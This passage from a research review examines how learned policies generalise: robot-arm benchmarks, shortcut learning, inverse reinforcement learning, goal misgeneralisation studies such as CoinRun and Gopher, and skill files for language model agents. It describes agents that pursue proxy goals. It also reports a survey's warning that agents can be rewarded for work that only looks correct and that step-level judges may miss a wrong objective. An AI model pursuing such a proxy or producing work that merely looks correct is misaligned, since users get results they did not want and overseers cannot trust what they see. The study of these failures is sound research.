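Rewording the instructions reduced success relatively little, but Fei and colleagues suspected that some models were not using the instructions. When they gave OpenVLA-OFT blank instructions, its success hardly changed on one group of tasks and fell substantially only on the group with the longest tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm usually reached for the original object.

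A driving policy trained on demonstrations can learn to brake when the dashboard brake light is on, even though braking is what turns on the light. A model trained to follow instructions can learn a similar shortcut. If a certain arrangement of objects always comes with the same task in training, the model can identify the task from the objects and ignore the instruction. Rewording the instruction then tests very little, because the model can succeed without using it.

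The wording of an instruction evidently affects what OpenVLA-OFT does, even if it often doesn't determine which object the model picks up. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added competing content to the instructions in *LIBERO-MOR*, the model kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate. It kept about 65% with the three other changes to the wording. Five of the seven models tested kept more than half of their normal success rate with the competing content, so this weakness is not common to the whole approach.

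### Whether newer models do better

On LIBERO-Plus, newer models are clearly more robust than OpenVLA and π0, but it is harder to say how much of this comes from model design. *ΔWAM* also lists a rerun of π0, which scored 69.4% over all changes, compared with 53.6% in the earlier run, and 61.0% with a moved camera, compared with 13.8%. The two π0 runs differed by almost as much as π0.5 differs from OpenVLA-OFT.

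ΔWAM's lead over π0.5 also depends on the averaging method. Its 87.8% total pools all the test cases. An unweighted average over the seven kinds of change puts π0.5 ahead, with 86.5% against 83.4% for ΔWAM.

A policy that is robust on one benchmark may not be robust on another. On RoboTwin 2.0-Plus, which applies the same seven kinds of change to two-arm tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 78.4% to 58.6%. With a different starting pose, it was only 27.6%, compared with 77.5% on LIBERO-Plus. ΔWAM did better overall, at 79.3%, but succeeded in only 19.1% of attempts when the camera moved.

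Chen and colleagues tested seven models, including π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, under 22 kinds of disturbance. The models' success rates were 79% to 97% without disturbances and 40% to 63% with them. π0.5 was again the most robust, but its success rate still fell from 97% to 63%. Some of these disturbances would trouble any controller, because they block part of the camera's view, delay the commands or make the instruction ambiguous. Part of the drop therefore reflects missing information rather than a failure to generalise, but the benchmark can't measure how much because it has no ideal controller for comparison.

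Changes to the scene are still fairly near transfer, since the task stays the same. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) includes a harder test. A vision-language-action model succeeded in 65% of attempts on its main tasks, but only 25% on held-out variants of object families it had trained on. When a second model predicted the outcomes of eight proposed actions and picked the best, these figures rose to 77% and 49%. With new objects or new motions, success stayed near zero with or without the second model, because choosing among proposals can't help if none of them is good.

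### Instructions that shape the policy

All of these policies have to learn from the data which features matter, although a teacher could simply name those features. In *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026), a person's instructions determine the structure of the policy, and the same person's demonstrations set its parameters.

A language model turns the instructions into a short program that links a few named quantities. In the simplest published example, the pressure on the accelerator depends on the gap between the desired speed and the current speed. If the desired speed is 60 and the car is going at 40, the program sets the accelerator to 0.2. Behavioural cloning then adjusts the desired speed and the strength of the response to fit the person's driving. A feature the program leaves out can't become a misleading cue. The system also describes the program in plain English, so the teacher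 can see which quantities it uses and add another instruction.

Zhu and colleagues compared this with an ordinary neural network that learned from demonstrations alone. Thirty-four people taught a car to drive in a simple racing game, 17 with each system. Of the 34, 29 had little or no experience developing AI. They could choose where on the track to start, test the car as often as they liked, and stop when they were satisfied. Their pay depended partly on the car's speed.

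On the training track, from a normal start, the two groups' cars reached similar average speeds (51.5 with InterPReT and 49.6 with the network). The InterPReT group had used about 5,500 recorded examples on average, and the other group about 9,700. The differences were larger in conditions that the teachers had not prepared for:

| Test of the finished policy | InterPReT's advantage in average speed | 95% confidence interval |
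|---|---|---|
| Ten unseen tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Training track, unusual starts | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Training track, random errors added to the actions | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

These are useful gains for cars that average about 50, but the intervals are wide. The teachers could hardly have predicted the gains, since the two groups gave similar answers when asked how well their car would do on other tracks.

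The language model's own knowledge of driving may have explained the gain. To check this, Zhu and colleagues had the model write a program without any instructions and trained that program on the same demonstrations. It did worse in every condition, as did an ordinary network that received the features mentioned in the instructions but not the structure. The full benefit therefore required both the participants' instructions and the structure. However, the demonstrations may have suited InterPReT better than the alternatives, because the people who gave them were watching and correcting its policy.

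The setting also suited the method because the policy received the car's speed, its heading and the position of the road ahead as labelled numbers, while a household robot would have to extract such quantities from camera images. Instructions also cannot make the car drive in ways the teacher has not demonstrated. If a teacher says "go fast" but drives slowly, the system learns that slow speed as the meaning of "fast".

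### Variety and repetition

Someone with time for 20 more demonstrations can repeat the same ones or vary them. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) offer a way to calculate the difference this choice makes. They studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to have its own cameras, rooms and tasks, so a model can often identify the task from how the scene looks. When told to put a spoon on a towel, three models trained on this collection instead picked up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the data.

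Xing and colleagues measure how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera's viewpoint, goes together with the task. The measure (normalised mutual information) is 0 if the viewpoint gives no clue to the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large batches of data that have no viewpoints or tasks in common, it equals

4 / (*C* + 4)

where *C* is the total variety of viewpoints and tasks within the batches, in bits. If each batch has one viewpoint and one task, *C* is 0 and the measure is 1. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in every combination, *C* is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. Recording every demonstration ten times changes neither figure.

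Overlap between the batches also helps. On a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues trained π0 to handle one object seen from camera A and another seen from camera B. When they swapped the cameras, it succeeded in 20% of attempts and often went for the wrong object. After they added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras, success with the swapped cameras rose to 75%, and the policy stopped choosing its task by the viewpoint. If half of the recordings from each camera show the third object, the measure falls from 1 to 0.4.

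Adding the third object also added data, and the experiment did not compare it with the same number of extra repetitions, so the amount of data could explain the result. A second remedy makes that less likely. When a program generated images of the original demonstrations as seen from the other camera, success rose to 55% without any new demonstrations.

Variety can also hurt if each new condition appears with only one task. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave every task its own viewpoint. Success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero, because the viewpoint now identified the task exactly. A teacher who moves the camera for each new task could easily produce such data by accident. With two objects and two cameras, five demonstrations of each of the four combinations would be better than ten of each object from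 its own camera.

Training on varied scenes also helped in LIBERO-Plus. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, and its overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Its score rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a different starting pose. The new data were more numerous as well as more varied, so variety may not account for the whole gain. The tests also used the same kinds of change as the training, so the result doesn't show how the model would cope with other kinds.

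Larger datasets can help. According to Kadam and Parsa, LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, although that many extra hours probably also added new scenes and objects. They also report that the variety of the data mattered more than its volume in tests of RT-1, an early robot model trained on about 130,000 recordings. For π0.5, data from other robots and environments were important for success in unfamiliar homes.

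Repeating demonstrations helps least when the new recordings preserve a misleading link or never show a recovery, as with the brake light and the near-identical laps. Repetition can still average out unsteady control and give the policy more examples of the precise movements a task needs. In the InterPReT study, the group without instructions recorded almost twice as much driving as the other group, which was enough to match its results on the training track but not on the new ones.

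## Goals inferred from demonstrations and dialogue

After Zhou and colleagues removed the bottle, the robot arm closed its gripper on air. It had copied the demonstrator's movements without inferring their purpose, which was to get hold of the bottle. An agent that had inferred this goal could have looked for the bottle elsewhere. A goal can still apply after the environment changes because many changes affect only how to reach it.

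A teacher can state a goal, as Rosie's teachers do. If the teacher only demonstrates, the agent has to infer the goal, and the standard method for this is inverse reinforcement learning. It looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is close to the best possible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of it. In a new environment, the agent then works out a new policy for the inferred reward.

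Because demonstrators make mistakes, many methods assume only that demonstrators are more likely to choose better routes. In the most common version, the probability of a route is proportional to exp(*R*), where *R* is the total reward along it. If one route earns a point more than another, the demonstrator is about 2.7 times as likely to take it. The agent adjusts its estimate of the reward to make the demonstrations as probable as possible.

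### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward that is the same for everything fits any demonstration, because no behaviour is then better than any other. Other wrong rewards are harder to spot. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an assistant that uses two of Alice's past bookings to learn how to book flights. Both times, she took the only non-stop flight, which left at night. Her true weights are −1 for each unit of cost, −5 for each stop and −3 for flying at night. The assistant infers weights of 1, −5 and 2 instead, which also explain both bookings.

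Suppose Alice next has to choose between two non-stop flights, a day flight that costs 3 units and a night flight that costs 9. The flights score −3 and −12 by her own weights but 3 and 11 by the assistant's, so the assistant books the night flight.

A small maze shows how learning the wrong reward can keep an agent on an old route. Four rooms form a square, with the start at the bottom left and the exit at the top right. During the lessons, a wall separates the bottom-right room from the exit, so the demonstrator goes up and then right. Every move subtracts 2 points, reaching the exit adds 8, and a run ends at the exit or after 20 moves. The agent learns a reward that is correct except that the two moves on the demonstrated route each add 1 point instead of subtracting 2.

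| Behaviour | Intended reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons: up, then right to the exit | 4 | 10 |
| Wall moved: right, then up to the exit | 4 | 4 |
| Wall moved: up, then push right against the wall until time runs out | −40 | 20 |

During the lessons, the demonstrated route is best under either reward. Once the wall moves to block that route, the agent still gets learned reward for pushing right in the top-left room, even though pushing no longer moves it. The agent has learned that the exit is valuable and could reach it in two moves, but it gets more reward by pushing against the wall.

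A demonstrator who sometimes took a wrong turn might reveal the difference between these two rewards. But some differences never show up in a fixed maze. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state *s*, the reward

*r*′ = *r* + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

has the same best policy as *r*. Here *s*′ is the next state and γ is the discount, which makes later rewards count for less. Researchers call this change reward shaping. With γ = 1, the agent gains a bonus for moving to a state with a higher Φ and loses the same amount when it moves back, so detours don't pay.

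Shaping is harmless as long as the agent calculates the bonus from the state it reaches. If the agent instead stores rewards by state and action, an action that leads somewhere new after a wall moves still earns the bonus for its old destination.

### A reward that depends only on the state

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed a method to keep such bonuses out of the reward. It trains two components against each other. A policy tries to behave like the demonstrator, and a classifier tries to tell the policy's steps from the demonstrator's. The classifier estimates the probability that a step came from the demonstrator as

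*D* = exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + π(*a*|*s*))

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the policy would take that action. The policy then practises to earn more of the reward log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is high for steps that look like the demonstrator's, and the cycle repeats.

To separate the goal from the shaping, Fu and colleagues split *f* into two parts:

*f* = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*)

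The function *h* has the same form as a shaping bonus, so it can absorb one. Only *g*, which depends on the state alone, is transferred to the new environment. In the maze, *g* could give the exit a value, but it cannot reward the action of pushing right.

Fu and colleagues prove that if a state-only reward reproduces the demonstrator's policy in one environment, it equals the true reward up to a constant and therefore works under any dynamics (the rules for how actions change the state). The proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state and that the demonstrator follows the noisy model of choice exactly. It also requires a chain of links between every pair of states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some third state.

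They tested transfer on two simulated tasks, using demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. In one task, a point had to reach a target in a maze by going left around a wall during training and right around it in the test. Only the version of their method whose reward depended on state alone led the point to the target consistently. The version whose reward also depended on actions encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

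In the other task, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and then the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, the ant learned to turn around to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. It scored 130, compared with 316 for an ant that practised with the true reward. A policy copied directly from the demonstrations scored −59.

That comparison favours the learned reward, because the ant with the reward could practise with its damaged body and the copied policy could not. But practice alone doesn't explain the result, because the action-dependent reward also allowed practice and the ant still failed to move forwards.

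Leaving actions out of the reward can lower performance when the task stays the same. On an unmodified running task called Half-Cheetah, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the demonstrator. The true reward in that task probably depended on more than the state. A household teacher's goals may also depend on more than the state, for example if the teacher cares about how gently the robot puts down a glass.

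### When a recovered reward transfers

Demonstrations of the same goal in different environments can also narrow down the reward. In the four-room maze, a single demonstration after the wall has moved would be enough to reject the wrong reward the agent learned, because the demonstrator would go right and then up, which earns only 4 points under that reward when 20 were available. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which experts who share a reward but face different dynamics reveal it up to a constant, so that an agent can reuse it anywhere.

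That result requires exact knowledge of the experts' policies, but a real agent sees only a limited number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how much this matters in an example with two states and two actions. An expert that wants to be in state 1 is observed in two environments. Its actions have no effect on the next state in one environment and very little in the other, so the opposite reward, for being in state 0, fits its behavior in both almost perfectly. These environments meet the earlier condition, but in a third one, where actions largely determine the next state, an agent with the opposite reward scores about 4.8 points below the best possible.

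Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the environments are. Demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments guarantee approximate transfer to any dynamics if the recovered reward fits the experts closely enough. Demonstrations from a single environment guarantee it only for small changes in the dynamics. They checked the theory in a grid world.

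An agent that can ask for demonstrations can choose which environments to see them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that first asks for demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it asks for the next demonstration wherever it expects to learn the most about the reward. In their experiments, the agent learned rewards that transferred as well as those learned by other methods, with up to five times fewer demonstrations.

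Their analysis also shows why repeating a demonstration may not help. If a difference between two rewards doesn't change the best behaviour in an environment, no number of demonstrations there will reveal it. Rosie similarly asks for a new board position when the current one fits two meanings of a word. But Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the agent already knows, so if a teacher cares about something else, moving to another environment won't add the missing feature.

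### Capable agents with the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when its designers supply the right reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a policy can earn a high reward in training by pursuing something that merely coincides with the intended goal. If the agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues that other goal, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares it to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, where the training situations also don't distinguish between several rewards.

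Their main example is CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how well trained agents cope with new levels. A character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 levels, then placed the coin at random in the test levels. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

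An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so its score should be compared with a control. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, and a simple script that kept moving right and sometimes jumped got it in 55.5%. The trained agent could have scored slightly higher because it avoids obstacles better. Shah and colleagues instead made the coin invisible in their own version, and the agent's score hardly changed.

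CoinRun has no teacher, but Shah and colleagues describe a similar failure in an agent that learned from a demonstrator. The agent must visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every game. It gains reward for a correct sphere, loses reward for a wrong one, and can see the reward it has received. In training, an expert bot visits the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappears partway through. The agent never gets a reward for following the bot, but following it is an easy way to find the order.

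Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with a bot that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, kept losing reward, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It could have started exploring in response to the losses, but training had never required it to stop following the demonstrator. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. This failure of capability lost less reward because the stuck agent didn't visit wrong spheres.

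*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, found that it also repeated a wrong route after the demonstrator had left. It is unclear whether the agent remembered the order of the spheres or only the path, because the experiments did not move the spheres when the demonstrator disappeared. The difference would matter for transfer, since a remembered order would still be useful after the spheres had moved.

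In the third case, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about arithmetic expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In every example, the computer asked the user for two unknown values and then gave the answer. They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 sets of examples for each number of unknowns. It produced suitable questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it also produced questions when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user had replied.

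The examples fit both asking only for missing values and always asking at least one question. But the prompt also stated the rule that the computer asks for unknown values and gives the result once it knows them all. This rule covered 6 + 2, yet Gopher still followed the pattern in the examples. So a correct instruction may not settle the goal if every demonstration also fits a simpler one. Shah and colleagues did not test the prompt with the examples removed, so the experiment doesn't show whether Gopher could have followed the rule without them.

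### How far varied training helps

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably after training with random coin positions in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000. More variety in coin positions helped further. In Shah and colleagues' version, an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

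Variety didn't help as quickly in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner, the agent learned to go to that corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent continued to rely on the corner, which was still a good guess, until the region was quite large.

Short training games can also hide a difference between goals. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step games, it destroyed the monsters but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step games, which included quiet periods after the monsters were gone, behaved almost exactly like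 one trained on 200-step games.

These fixes worked because the experimenters knew what to vary. A teacher at home may not realise that the coin has always been at the end or that the demonstrator has always been right. The developers of the agent that followed bad demonstrators suggested training it with a wider range of partners, but Shah and colleagues did not test this.

An automatic search can find some of the missing variety. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents on levels chosen for high regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's own score. This helped reduce goal misgeneralisation. An agent that always runs to the end has high regret on levels with the coin in the middle, so the search would pick these levels often even if they are rare. Choosing the levels with the lowest expected scores is less reliable,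 because on some levels every agent scores low, whether or not it has the right goal. The search needs a source of levels that includes the informative ones, and a correct reward for scoring them.

Armstrong and colleagues' agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and came up with two candidate goals, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between two pictures, each showing success under one of the goals. After further practice with the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of the test levels, compared with 65.4% for an agent that pursued the average of the two goals without asking anyone.

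This result is encouraging for interactive teaching because a single answer from the person added about six percentage points. But the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, so the result falls short of the solution that Armstrong and colleagues claim. Unlike the standard agent, it also practised on levels with randomly placed coins, which may account for some of the improvement. The algorithm that produced the candidate goals belongs to the company of some of the researchers and is not public, so others can't easily check how it would do with more than two plausible goals.

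### Wrong goals in current agents

In Fei and colleagues' 2025 tests, the robot arm that reached for the soup instead of the tomato sauce failed in a similar way. It could still make the movement, but it pursued the task paired with that scene in training. Closing the gripper on air is closer to a failure of capability. One model can have both problems, and its success rate doesn't show how many failures came from each.

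A wrong goal can also go unnoticed for longer in language model agents. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) warns that training on people's feedback may reward an agent for work that looks correct, even if it isn't. Over a long task, a small difference between the goal this feedback rewards and the intended one can affect many actions before anyone notices.

One remedy is to have a second model judge each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. According to the survey, the evidence for this comes mainly from mathematics, where a judge can check each step in isolation. That evidence doesn't show that such judges can detect when an agent is pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. In the flight example, every step of the search and booking could be correct even though Alice never wanted that flight.

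### Is it really a goal?

It may be misleading to say that these agents have goals. Gopher may have learned only that a question comes before an answer. The CoinRun agent may have learned a habit of moving right. Similarly, de Haan et al.'s driving policy could learn to brake when a dashboard light is on, but matching the light would not normally be described as its goal.

Shah and colleagues define goals by the agent's behaviour, without making claims about what happens inside it. Behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralisation also requires that the agent could do the intended task in the new setting, or could quickly learn to. The same behaviour is often consistent with several goals, so explaining it by a goal is useful only if the explanation predicts what the agent will do next.

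The CoinRun agent's behaviour in normal levels fits both "move right" and "go to the end wall". To distinguish between these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which supports "move right".

The same test is also evidence against the agent having a single inner goal. One part of its network chooses actions, and another estimates how much reward will follow. Neither followed the coin. The part that estimates reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, while the part that chooses actions sent the agent straight past it.

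Langosco and colleagues also propose a statistical test for whether behaviour is goal-directed. It compares how probable the behaviour would be for agents that pursue various goals and for simple devices that only react to what is in front of them. In a grid world, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong place came from a goal-directed agent, and about 7% for a path that wandered at random after an unfamiliar start. However, the researchers generated these paths with scripts, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. The test therefore shows that the distinction can be made precise, but it does not establish whether the CoinRun agent is goal-directed.

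The word "goal" is most justified when an agent reaches the same end in different ways. The agent that followed the bad demonstrator got around obstacles in many landscapes to stay with its partner, and "follow the partner" predicts this behavior better than any fixed list of movements. Gopher's needless question is weaker evidence of a goal because the test varied little besides the arithmetic, so continuing a familiar pattern explains the question just as well.

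The distinction also affects how a teacher should fix a failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of what its actions will do and a separate model of the reward. If the agent fails because it mispredicts the effects of its actions, improving those predictions should help. If the reward model is wrong, better predictions can make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. In the four-room maze, an agent with the faulty reward and a perfect map would push against the wall for all 19 remaining moves.

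## Written skills taught to language model agents

A lesson in ordinary language is easier to inspect, edit and delete than a faulty reward, which is hard to correct because people can't easily read it. For language model agents, such a lesson is often a skill, a folder that contains a file of instructions and sometimes scripts, templates or reference documents. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections, including some duplicates, compared with 37,000 in a count from January 2026.

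To acquire a skill, the agent attempts a practice task. A teacher, either a person or a stronger model, comments on the attempt, and the agent or the teacher writes down what to do next time. Later, a new session starts with no memory of the practice. The harness, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its actions, typically shows the agent a short description of each available skill. If one seems relevant, the agent opens the full instructions and follows them. The model's weights stay the same, unlike in fine-tuning, so anything the new session gains from the practice has to be in the skill's files.

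Suppose a user teaches an agent to rename every file ending in ".txt" in a project. The agent could write a faulty skill if the practice project had no subfolders and it recorded a command that skips them. Retrieval could fail if the user later asks the agent to "convert my notes" and the skill's description mentions only text files. The agent could also misjudge whether the skill applies and rename files that another program needs under their old names. Even with a suitable skill, execution could fail if the harness limits the number of actions and the agent renames a thousand files one at a time.

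### Advice during practice

In *Socratic Skill Learning*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a teacher should give advice during practice or wait until the end. They built SkillTransferBench, a set of 408 cases in 35 families, covering areas such as databases, web services, finance and office work. The cases in a family share a goal but differ in their details. In one family, the agent must recover a damaged database, and the cases differ in how the data are encoded and which parts are damaged.

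The main experiment used 22 families. The learner, Qwen3.7 Plus, practised on one case from each family, and new sessions of the same model then attempted 155 other cases with the finished skill. The teacher was a stronger model, Qwen3.7 Max. After each of three practice rounds, a new session tried the practice case with the current skill, and the learner received the result. Zhu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times.

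The score is the average percentage of hidden checks passed, with each family counting equally. A complete solution passes all of them.

| Who wrote the skill, and when advice came | Score | 95% interval for the gain | Complete solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 72.3 | | 32.5% |
| Teacher wrote it alone | 72.8 | −5.5 to 6.6 | 40.4% |
| Learner, with advice after each round of practice | 74.8 | −3.4 to 7.9 | 40.4% |
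| Learner, with a review every ten actions | 80.1 | 3.5 to 12.7 | 49.5% |
| Learner, with reviews of unresolved questions | 80.5 | 3.5 to 13.6 | 50.8% |

In the last row, the teacher attached a question to each lesson and specified what evidence would settle it. It reviewed the work again only when an unsettled question came up or changed. The teacher used 62% fewer tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) this way than with a review every ten actions.

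Advice during practice raised the score by about eight points. The gains were uneven, and four of the 22 families account for about two-thirds of the gain from reviews every ten actions. The database recovery score rose from 47 to 88.

The skills the stronger model wrote alone hardly changed the average score, even though they produced more complete solutions. They improved 58 cases and worsened 41. With a review every ten actions, 72 cases improved and 24 got worse.

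### Timing or amount

The learner did the practice and wrote the skill in both conditions, so comparing advice during practice with advice afterwards is a fairly direct test of timing. Reviews every ten actions scored 5.3 points higher than advice afterwards (interval 2.3 to 9.1). Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that the learner can test early advice while it is still investigating, whereas later advice competes with a skill already shaped by the learner's earlier choices.

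The amount of advice is unlikely to explain why the learner did better. Reviews every ten actions produced nearly four lessons per skill on average, while the teacher who waited could give at most three. But reviews of unresolved questions produced only about two lessons per skill, and the learner scored just as high with them.

The evidence on how often to review is weaker. The three repetitions with reviews every ten actions scored 77.2, 79.9 and 83.1. Reviews every five actions and every 20 actions both scored 77.6, which is within that range, so any advantage of reviewing every ten actions could be chance.

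Zhu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek and Kimi models as learners and teachers on a smaller set of ten task families. Reviews every ten actions again worked better than advice after practice, by 2.5 and 4.1 points. They ran each test only once, and the interval for DeepSeek's gain over no skill was −4.6 to 13.0.

### Where the skills lowered scores

In finance, the score fell by an average of 5.5 points with the skills that the teacher wrote alone, but the effect varied widely between tasks. The score rose from 73 to 100 on reports in which the agent had to find an incorrect figure, and fell from 92 to 60 on a task that involved sorting financial documents and extracting amounts from them.

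Advice after practice caused negative transfer on systems tasks, lowering the score by 4.9 points. It raised the score on database recovery from 47 to 71, but the score on another kind of damaged database fell from 92 to 57, which was the main source of the overall loss.

In one family of tasks, the agent had to search noisy records for bank transactions belonging to a group of people. It scored 68 without a skill. All six methods that Zhu and colleagues tried for producing skills, including two adapted from other research, lowered the score. The smallest drop, about three points, came from the method that used reviews of unresolved questions.

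Success on the practice case gave little warning of such problems. After the third round with reviews every ten actions, new sessions scored 99.0 on the practice cases and 80.1 on the other cases. Part of this gap may come from the choice of families, since Zhu and colleagues kept only those in which the untaught model had failed to fully solve some cases. Still, a teacher who retested only the practice case would have thought nearly every skill was finished.

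Testing the practice case in a new session exposed some problems. In one run, the learner wrote a skill for building a web service, but a new session passed only six of nine checks. The service could connect to the wrong database if it started from a different folder. After further advice, the learner reproduced the fault and changed how the service found its database.

### When the teacher's check was wrong

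The learner didn't always copy the advice into the skill. In one run, it was practising finding an incorrect figure in a financial report. The teacher suggested recalculating the reported figures from other entries and searching more generally for arithmetic relations between them. The learner wrote a script to do this. The script flagged four figures and selected the one on line 140, but the only error was the gross margin on line 210.

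After looking at the output, the learner replaced the general search with accounting relations. Dividing 520.4 by 842.0 gave a gross margin of 61.8%, but the report gave 60.8%, and the revised script flagged only line 210. The finished skill also distinguished figures the script contradicted from figures it could not check.

In a new session, the agent used the skill on an unfamiliar cash-flow report. The subtotals added up to 8,000, but the report gave a net increase of 6,270. The agent identified the error and passed all four checks.

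If the learner had recorded the teacher's suggestion without testing it, later sessions would probably have repeated the false alarms. The example shows how testing advice can improve a skill, but it does not show that advice during practice works best for this kind of task. The teacher's own skills scored 100 in this task family, compared with 92 for reviews every ten actions.

### What the learner knew in advance

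Before practising, the learner received a description of what could change within the family. For the financial reports, it listed the structure of the report, the accounting relations, the type of error and the precision of the answer. Such a description removes much of the ambiguity that a single example usually leaves. It is a little like telling the robot with the red cubes that the colour of the objects may change but their shape will not.

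The untaught agent skipped the practice stage, so some of the gain over no skill could come from information in this description. The description alone can't explain the benefit of advice during practice, because the teacher also had the description when writing skills by itself, and those skills added only half a point.

It is also unclear how well a person could do the teacher's job. When reviews came every ten actions, the teacher processed about 250,000 tokens per review, including text it had already seen, which is far more than a person could read each time. A human expert might notice a mistake after reading much less, but the experiment did not test this. Every test case also came from the same family as its practice case, so the results don't show whether learning to recover a database would help with a different kind of task.

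### Skills on different tasks

In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to a different task. Their method collects records of many attempts, suggests changes to the skill from each record separately, and merges the suggestions. It favours changes that several records support, much as Aileen keeps facts that recur across examples. It uses no outside teacher, although it can start from a skill that a person wrote. When Zhu and colleagues adapted the method to learn from a single practice case, it scored 76.1, between the scores for advice after practice and advice during practice.

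Ni and colleagues built skills from 200 spreadsheet-editing tasks, then tested them on other spreadsheet tasks and on questions about tables. In the most striking result, a 35-billion-parameter model developed a skill from its failed attempts, and a 122-billion-parameter model used it on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about tables from Wikipedia. The larger model scored 81.4% with this skill, compared with 21.5% without a skill and 23.7% with one it had drafted from general knowledge.

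The same skill did not help the larger model on the held-out spreadsheet-editing tasks, where the model scored 27.2% with the skill and 27.7% without it. The skill may have contained something useful for answering questions about spreadsheet files, such as how to read a file or submit an answer, but little that helped with editing, though the scores alone can't confirm this.

Other skills transferred badly. One was a human-written spreadsheet skill, revised using only the larger model's successful attempts. It raised the model's score on the editing tasks by 18 points but lowered its score on WikiTableQuestions by 10.

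How much work a skill covers also affects how well it transfers. In *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote skills from their own attempts at sets of tasks. Some agents wrote one skill per task, while others divided tasks into subtasks and wrote one skill per subtask. A whole-task skill might cover finding a set of receipts, adding them up and emailing the total. Adding up receipts could be useful in another task, but the whole sequence probably wouldn't be.

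The tests covered 11 models and three benchmarks, with tasks in everyday apps, office software and data science. On average, the changes in success compared with the same agent without skills were:

| | Skill written as text | Skill written as code |
|---|---|---|
| One skill per whole task | −1.2 points | −4.1 points |
| One skill per subtask | +1.9 points | +0.5 points |

The effects were larger for some models. On AppWorld, which tests agents on simulated apps, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success fell from 68.1% to 52.3% with whole-task skills in code, but rose from 68.3% to 77.5% with subtask skills in code. Qwen3-235B was one of the exceptions to the general pattern, improving from 7.4% to 18.0% with whole-task skills in text.

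Dividing a task into subtasks helps even without skills, so these comparisons needed two untaught controls, one with the division and one without. On AppWorld, division alone raised average success from 10.4% to 14.8%, and adding text skills raised it to 16.5%. The skills therefore added only 1.7 points, but a comparison without the second control would have credited them with the full 6.1.

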